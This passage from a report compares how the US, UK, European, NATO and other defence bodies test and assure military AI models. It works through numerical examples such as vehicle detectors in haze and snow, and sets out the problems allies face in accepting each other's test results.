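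DOT&E's supporters can reply that independent tests regularly find serious problems. In fiscal 2025, the office judged 4 of 11 systems operationally effective and 3 of 13 suitable, meaning reliable and practical enough to use and maintain. Few of these were AI systems, and the samples are too small to show that weapons are getting worse. The results do suggest that a programme's confidence in its own product can't replace a test. In 10 of its 28 system evaluation reports, the office lacked the data from early fielding and early tests to make a full assessment.

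GAO reports that the staff cuts increase the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls, but it did not confirm a case in which this had happened. Such a case would be hard to find because fewer people are looking. The risk is probably greater for trained models than for most equipment, since a detector's failure to find trucks under snow stays hidden until someone tests it in snow.

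Testing slows development less when testers start early. GAO compared the Department's policies with those of companies that develop complex products quickly, and found that these companies involve testers from the beginning, test repeatedly and collect user feedback throughout. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies*, the Department agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly agreed with five. The Navy rejected the remaining one, which was to formalise user feedback in test plans, because it believed its policy already covered this. Early involvement takes staff, however, and a reviewer with too many programmes is more likely to see a test plan only when it is nearly finished.

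Oversight doesn't necessarily prevent fielding either. The Air Force already flies the KC-46A tanker, although its initial operational testing began in May 2019 and can't finish until the manufacturer improves the camera system that operators use for refuelling. DOT&E has kept reporting the faults. The Department could test the claim about delay by comparing, for each late programme, the days spent waiting for DOT&E's approval with the days spent repairing faults that testers found.

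## Proposals from outside the United States

Other armed forces are buying similar models and must decide how much evidence to require before using them. The UK Ministry of Defence issued the directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, also known as JSP 936, in 2024. The European Defence Agency, through which European Union countries cooperate on defence, published the white paper *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* in 2025. NATO's members agreed in 2021 on six principles for the responsible use of AI, including reliability. The table compares the three.

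| | UK directive | European white paper and its annex | NATO principles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does it bind anyone? | Yes, all Ministry of Defence staff | No | Only as a political commitment by members |
| Must results be reproducible? | No explicit rule | Reproducibility is a property to measure | Not mentioned |
| How is the domain of use stated? | As an operational design domain, which programmes must define | As an operational design domain, from which testers derive their criteria | As "explicit, well-defined use cases" |
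| Is there a reliability figure? | No, programmes must set their own targets | No, only suggested metrics | No |
| What happens when the model changes? | Testers must check both old and new behaviour | A faster kind of approval, which nobody has designed yet | Testing continues throughout the system's life |

None of them sets a minimum score for a vehicle detector. The directive and the annex also report no test results, so they give no evidence of how well their processes work.

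### The British directive

JSP 936 covers more kinds of AI than the American operational test manual, which excludes generative AI. Its examples include object detection, reinforcement learning for command and control, tools that suggest courses of action, and language models for human resources. A British programme that wants to use a language model to sort job applications must therefore follow binding rules on verification. JSP 936 does not cover internet search engines, predictive text on phones or low-risk office tools.

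The UK Ministry of Defence allows some flexibility in applying the directive's compulsory rules. In its cover note, it calls the directive an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools are unfinished. Organisations that can't comply yet may postpone some of the work, but they should understand the risk and plan a route to compliance. Programmes may also tailor the rules if they assess and manage the additional risk.

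Programmes must define the system's operational design domain and test across all of it, including its boundaries and realistic edge cases. They must show that the system behaves safely outside that domain. When the ministry buys a civilian robot or autonomous vehicle, staff must also identify the "military delta", the difference between the conditions it was designed for and those it will meet in military use. For a drone that surveys farms, the delta might include smoke, radio jamming and people trying to hide from it. Testers can then concentrate on those conditions, provided they trust the manufacturer's results for ordinary farmland.

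The ministry also requires measures that keep the system within known limits of place, time or function, which is more demanding than writing a warning in a manual. For example, software could disable the vehicle detector whenever the drone's position and the date make snow likely.

For reliability, programmes must define performance targets and demonstrate them with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. The ministry declines to provide a scale for this, so the officials who own the risk must decide what is enough. Two officials could comply while setting different requirements for the same detector. One might ask for a reliability of 0.90 at 90% confidence, which takes 22 patrols without a failure, and the other might ask for 0.99 at 95% confidence, which takes 299 such patrols.

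Where AI replaces people or older software, programmes must consider whether the existing targets are still acceptable. If they are, the ministry suggests showing that the new system is "Globally At Least Equivalent" to them. Suppose analysts and a detector miss the following shares of vehicles:

| | Clear air | Haze | Overall, 20% haze | Overall, 60% haze |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Analysts | 12% | 20% | 13.6% | 16.8% |
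| Detector | 4% | 35% | 10.2% | 22.6% |

The detector is better than analysts overall where haze is uncommon and worse where it is common, so a programme can't claim equivalence without saying where the system will operate. Even in the clearer region, a crew flying in haze would be worse off with the detector. The comparison also needs a measured baseline, but many units have probably never counted how many vehicles their analysts miss.

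British programmes must keep three separate data sets: training data, test data that developers use to decide when to stop training, and verification data for a separate team. The ministry recommends collecting the verification data separately "where possible" but doesn't require it. A programme could comply by randomly splitting one collection, which would leave near-identical video frames in different sets. The ministry anticipates part of this problem, since it wants verification data to include cases at and beyond the edge of the domain.

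Programmes must keep all data that influence the output under configuration control, which means recording every version and change, and they should document their training settings. Another team could use these records to repeat the training, but no rule requires a second team to reproduce a result.

After an update, testers must check that the model has gained the intended new behaviour and kept the old. The ministry lists regression testing as one method and catastrophic forgetting as one danger. If a programme changes the processor or operating system, it must demonstrate satisfactory performance again. Programmes must also monitor the model's performance and its surroundings at an "appropriate" rate. According to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, the duties to monitor and re-assure models have not yet led to concrete contract terms. A supplier could therefore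 deliver a detector without having to provide the logs needed for monitoring.

The UK Ministry of Defence also offers practical help in a handbook from its Defence AI Centre, which Whittaker describes in *AI and Defence*. The handbook has templates for model cards and for system cards, which record the risks of a whole system and its environment. It treats assurance as a cycle that teams repeat throughout a system's life. Dstl, the ministry's research arm, gave earlier advice in *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021) and also helped fund the reliability estimate built from small cells. Dstl distinguishes confidence in an algorithm from confidence in the system that uses it, much as American testers distinguish the model from the AI-enabled system.

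Who gives approval depends on how serious the ethical risk is. Programmes send the highest risks to the ministry's second most senior official or, exceptionally, to ministers, and major ones to a committee that oversees all of defence. Lesser risks stay within the organisation that runs the programme. If evidence about a model is too weak for the risk the model poses, the ministry says the programme must not adopt AI. But the directive doesn't create an outside test office like DOT&E, so for most systems the same organisation sets the target and judges whether the evidence meets it.

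### Europe's list of properties

European defence ministries approved the white paper, but the agency describes the paper's approach as "food for thought". Ten of the 16 named authors work for companies, including Airbus, Thales and MBDA. They bring practical knowledge of how suppliers develop AI, but some of their employers would have to pass any tests based on the paper.

The European Defence Agency proposes that buyers write the properties they need into the technical specification. Before the critical design review, at which the customer decides whether a detailed design is ready to build, the team lists the risks and links each one to measurable properties. Trials then measure those properties to check whether the design has reduced the risks. For the vehicle detector, a risk might be that it misses trucks in haze. The property would be robustness, and the metric could be the drop in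 recall between clear and hazy images, though someone would still have to decide how large a drop is acceptable. The remedy might be more hazy training images.

The European Defence Agency defines reproducibility in an annex, as one of 45 properties. A process is reproducible if a team that repeats it with the same inputs gets the same results, or similar ones "according to specified similarity criteria". This is useful because a programme must say in advance what counts as similar. For example, two training runs might produce detectors whose accuracy differs by half a percentage point but which disagree on 6% of images. The detectors are similar if the criterion is accuracy within one percentage point, but not if it is agreement on 95% of images. The definition doesn't require a different team to repeat the process, so a developer could satisfy it by retraining its own model.

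The annex treats reliability as consistently correct behaviour in operation and suggests measuring five things:

- performance on data similar to the training data
- performance on slightly different data
- the ability to recognise very different data
- whether the model's stated confidence is accurate, so that about 80% of outputs with 80% confidence are right
- resistance to inputs that someone has altered to deceive it

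These are sensible tests, but together they don't give the probability that a detector will complete a patrol without a serious miss. The agency cites the article *Why Improving AI Reliability Metrics May Not Lead to Reliability* as its reference for the list.

Some of the other metrics suit ordinary equipment better than trained models. For availability, the agency gives the usual formula:

availability = mean time to failure / (mean time to failure + mean time to recovery)

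A detector that runs for 250 hours between breakdowns and takes 5 hours to restart has an availability of 250 / 255, or about 98%. Unless testers define a missed truck as a failure, the detector would have the same availability even if it missed every truck, because availability measures only the share of time the system is running.

The metric for stability is also a poor match for its definition. A stable learning process produces much the same model after a small change in the training data, and a stable model gives much the same output after a small change in the input. The agency suggests measuring stability with the population stability index. If two versions of a detector mark the same share of tiles as containing a vehicle, the index computed from their outputs is zero, even if they mark different tiles. Counting the tiles on which they disagree would be easier and more informative.

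The annex includes no suggested metric for 14 of the 45 properties, including predictability and certification. A ministry could still use the annex as a checklist, but two ministries that both claimed to follow it might run very different tests.

### Testing an update overnight

The white paper's development process is shaped like a W. Engineers often draw ordinary development as a V that runs down from requirements to detailed design, then up through tests that correspond to each level of design. The W adds another descent and ascent because the model needs testing in two places. Engineers first develop the model, reduce its size if necessary, and verify it on a host platform such as a computing cluster. They then adapt it to the target platform, such as an aircraft's computer, and verify it again there. Testers also treat the model and the software that prepares its inputs and outputs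 as a single component, since even a perfect model will fail if the software crops the image wrongly.

The European Defence Agency gives an example in which an enemy covers its anti-aircraft missile batteries with vegetation overnight. A detector on a fighter aircraft stops recognising them, so engineers need to retrain it before the next mission. The agency argues that repeating the full approval process for the retrained detector could take too long, and that ministries will have to work with the approval authorities to create a quicker one. It doesn't propose how that process would work.

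A shortage of images of the new camouflage is likely to be a bigger obstacle than computing time. Suppose reconnaissance has produced 40 independent pictures of camouflaged batteries, and engineers train on 30 and keep 10 for testing. Even if the new model finds all 10, the zero-failure rule shows only that its detection rate is at least about 74%, at 95% confidence. Keeping more pictures for testing would improve the test but probably make the model worse.

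Overnight regression tests could show the approving authority whether the update had damaged the detector's performance on familiar targets. The authority would have weaker evidence that the detector worked on the new targets, but could limit the risk by approving the update for one mission and requiring pilots to confirm each detection.

### NATO and other countries

NATO has tried to make its AI principles testable. In February 2023, its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began work on a certification standard for responsible AI, which it planned to finish by the end of that year. In November 2024, the UK Ministry of Defence still described the standard as under development. In its revised AI strategy of July 2024, NATO aims for alliance-wide arrangements for testing, evaluation, verification and validation, which would draw on test centres linked to DIANA, its programme for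 defence start-ups. The AI handbook from JAPCC, a NATO-accredited air-power centre, lists the testing and certification of adaptive systems as a challenge.

India launched its Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI) framework on October 17, 2024. According to The Week's *Defence ops to get smarter* (2024), its five principles begin with reliability and robustness, followed by safety and security. The Government of India later told the United Nations that it "is developing" such a framework, so the framework's status is not entirely clear. Gowri (2026) credits India with building institutions for military AI, including a Defence AI Council, but sees a need for comprehensive regulatory mechanisms. JSA, an Indian law firm, names weak coordination and a lack of legal enforceability as obstacles to implementing India's policies.

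*A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, an Australian technical report published in 2021, offers a checklist, a risk matrix and a more formal assurance plan for high-risk programmes. These help teams identify and record ethical and legal risks, but the report is not binding policy. A later Australian defence policy makes test and evaluation a key control on AI but does not explain how to do it.

France already had a procurement directorate that tests equipment for its forces, and in 2024 it created a defence AI agency. France, Australia and South Korea have endorsed a non-binding declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023. Its signatories agree to test AI within well-defined uses and throughout its life, but each country decides how to test.

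China has not endorsed the declaration. In a December 2021 position paper on military AI, it urged countries to keep improving the technology's safety, reliability and controllability, but the paper set no test standard. China's national military standards, the GJB series, include reliability tests for equipment, but the series is only partly public.

Outside analysts often rely on Chinese military journals. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese-language articles and found that defence experts worried about the quality of military data and the trustworthiness of AI. Such articles are evidence of what individual experts think and may be franker than official documents, but they can't establish which tests the armed forces require.

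### Accepting an ally's test results

If Britain has tested a detector thoroughly, a smaller ally would save a great deal by accepting the results. France, Germany, Britain and the United States set a precedent when they agreed to accept each other's tests and evaluations and wrote common procedures for testing vehicles, ammunition and other conventional equipment. A braking test on a dry, level track should give much the same result in any of the four countries. For a trained model, the allies also have to agree on the images, the labels and the scoring rule.

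Even their vocabulary differs. The table compares the names of two data sets.

| Purpose of the data | UK | European Defence Agency | US |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers check progress and adjust the model | Test data | Validation data | Validation data |
| Independent testers evaluate the model | Verification data | Test data | Independent test set |

If a British supplier reports 95% accuracy on "test data", the developer may have kept training the model until it reached 95% on those images. A European reader could easily mistake this figure for an independent result.

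Common image formats solve only part of the problem. NATO has standards for exchanging still images and video, but two countries can label the same picture differently or disagree about what counts as a correct detection. Testers often divide the area that the detector's box shares with the true box by the total area the two boxes cover. Suppose each box is 10 metres by 4, and the detector's box is 2 metres too far along the road:

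overlap = (8 × 4) / (40 + 40 − 32) = 32 / 48 ≈ 0.67

The same detection can be correct at a threshold of 0.5 and a miss at 0.75. An ally can't convert the final score from one threshold to the other without the output for each image.

Allies also need to compare their domains of use. Suppose Britain reports that the detector misses 1% of vehicles in clear air and 10% in haze but has not tested it in snow. A northern ally expects 50% of its use in clear air, 35% in haze and 15% in snow. If the detector misses a share s of vehicles in snow, its overall miss rate for the ally is

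0.50 × 1% + 0.35 × 10% + 0.15 × s = 4% + 0.15 × s

The overall miss rate could be anywhere from 4% to 19%. If the ally will accept 6%, the detector may miss at most 13.3% of vehicles in snow. Under the zero-failure rule, the ally can demonstrate this at 95% confidence with 21 independent snow cases and no misses, provided it accepts the British figures as exact. It needs to test only the part of its domain that the British tests did not cover, just as British staff test only the military delta of a civilian product. If the British reported only a single average, the ally would have to test its whole domain.

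Results for teams of people and AI are harder to transfer. The ally's analysts may have different training, less time per image or more experience with snow, so the ally should at least repeat that part of the test with them.

The ally also can't judge whether hidden test images resemble its own conditions without seeing at least a sample, but each additional holder makes a leak to the supplier more likely. If several allies use the same hidden set on different versions of a model, the supplier can combine their scores to tune the next version. The ally could send its model to Britain for scoring instead, but the supplier may refuse to share the parameters, and export controls may forbid the transfer. The UK Ministry of Defence requires a model developed from classified data to be classified at least as highly as the data, so an ally without the right clearance might be unable to receive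 either the images or the model.

A jointly run laboratory could hold hidden images from several countries, test models on them and release only the scores for each condition. It would also need to publish a cryptographic hash of each model file so that an ally could confirm it had received the version tested. NATO's planned test arrangements might eventually provide such a service, but members would have to trust the laboratory with their images and their suppliers' models.

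Under a British directive, the officer responsible for AI in an organisation must be satisfied that AI from abroad meets British policy before British forces use it. The organisation must also have a statement of ethical assurance for it. The directive does not require testers to repeat an ally's tests, nor does it say that those tests are enough, so British forces may be able to accept foreign evidence.

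In a letter of June 10, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2026), Britain's defence leaders promised to identify priorities for shared trials with allies and to seek access to advanced American models. They also plan to work with the government's AI Security Institute to explore ways to evaluate "any model, from any supplier for any task". Such evaluations would reduce Britain's dependence on foreign results, but covering "any task" is very ambitious because each task needs its own test.

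An ally can also check foreign results with a small test of its own. Suppose Britain reports 90% accuracy on 2,000 images, and the ally tests the same model on 200 independent images of the same kind. If the true accuracy is the same, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of

√(0.9 × 0.1 × (1 / 2,000 + 1 / 200)) ≈ 0.022

The ally's score should therefore fall within about 4.4 points of Britain's in 95% of such checks. A score of 75% would point to a serious problem, such as the wrong model file or a different box format. But a check of this size would miss a real 3-point drop in accuracy on the ally's images about seven times in ten.
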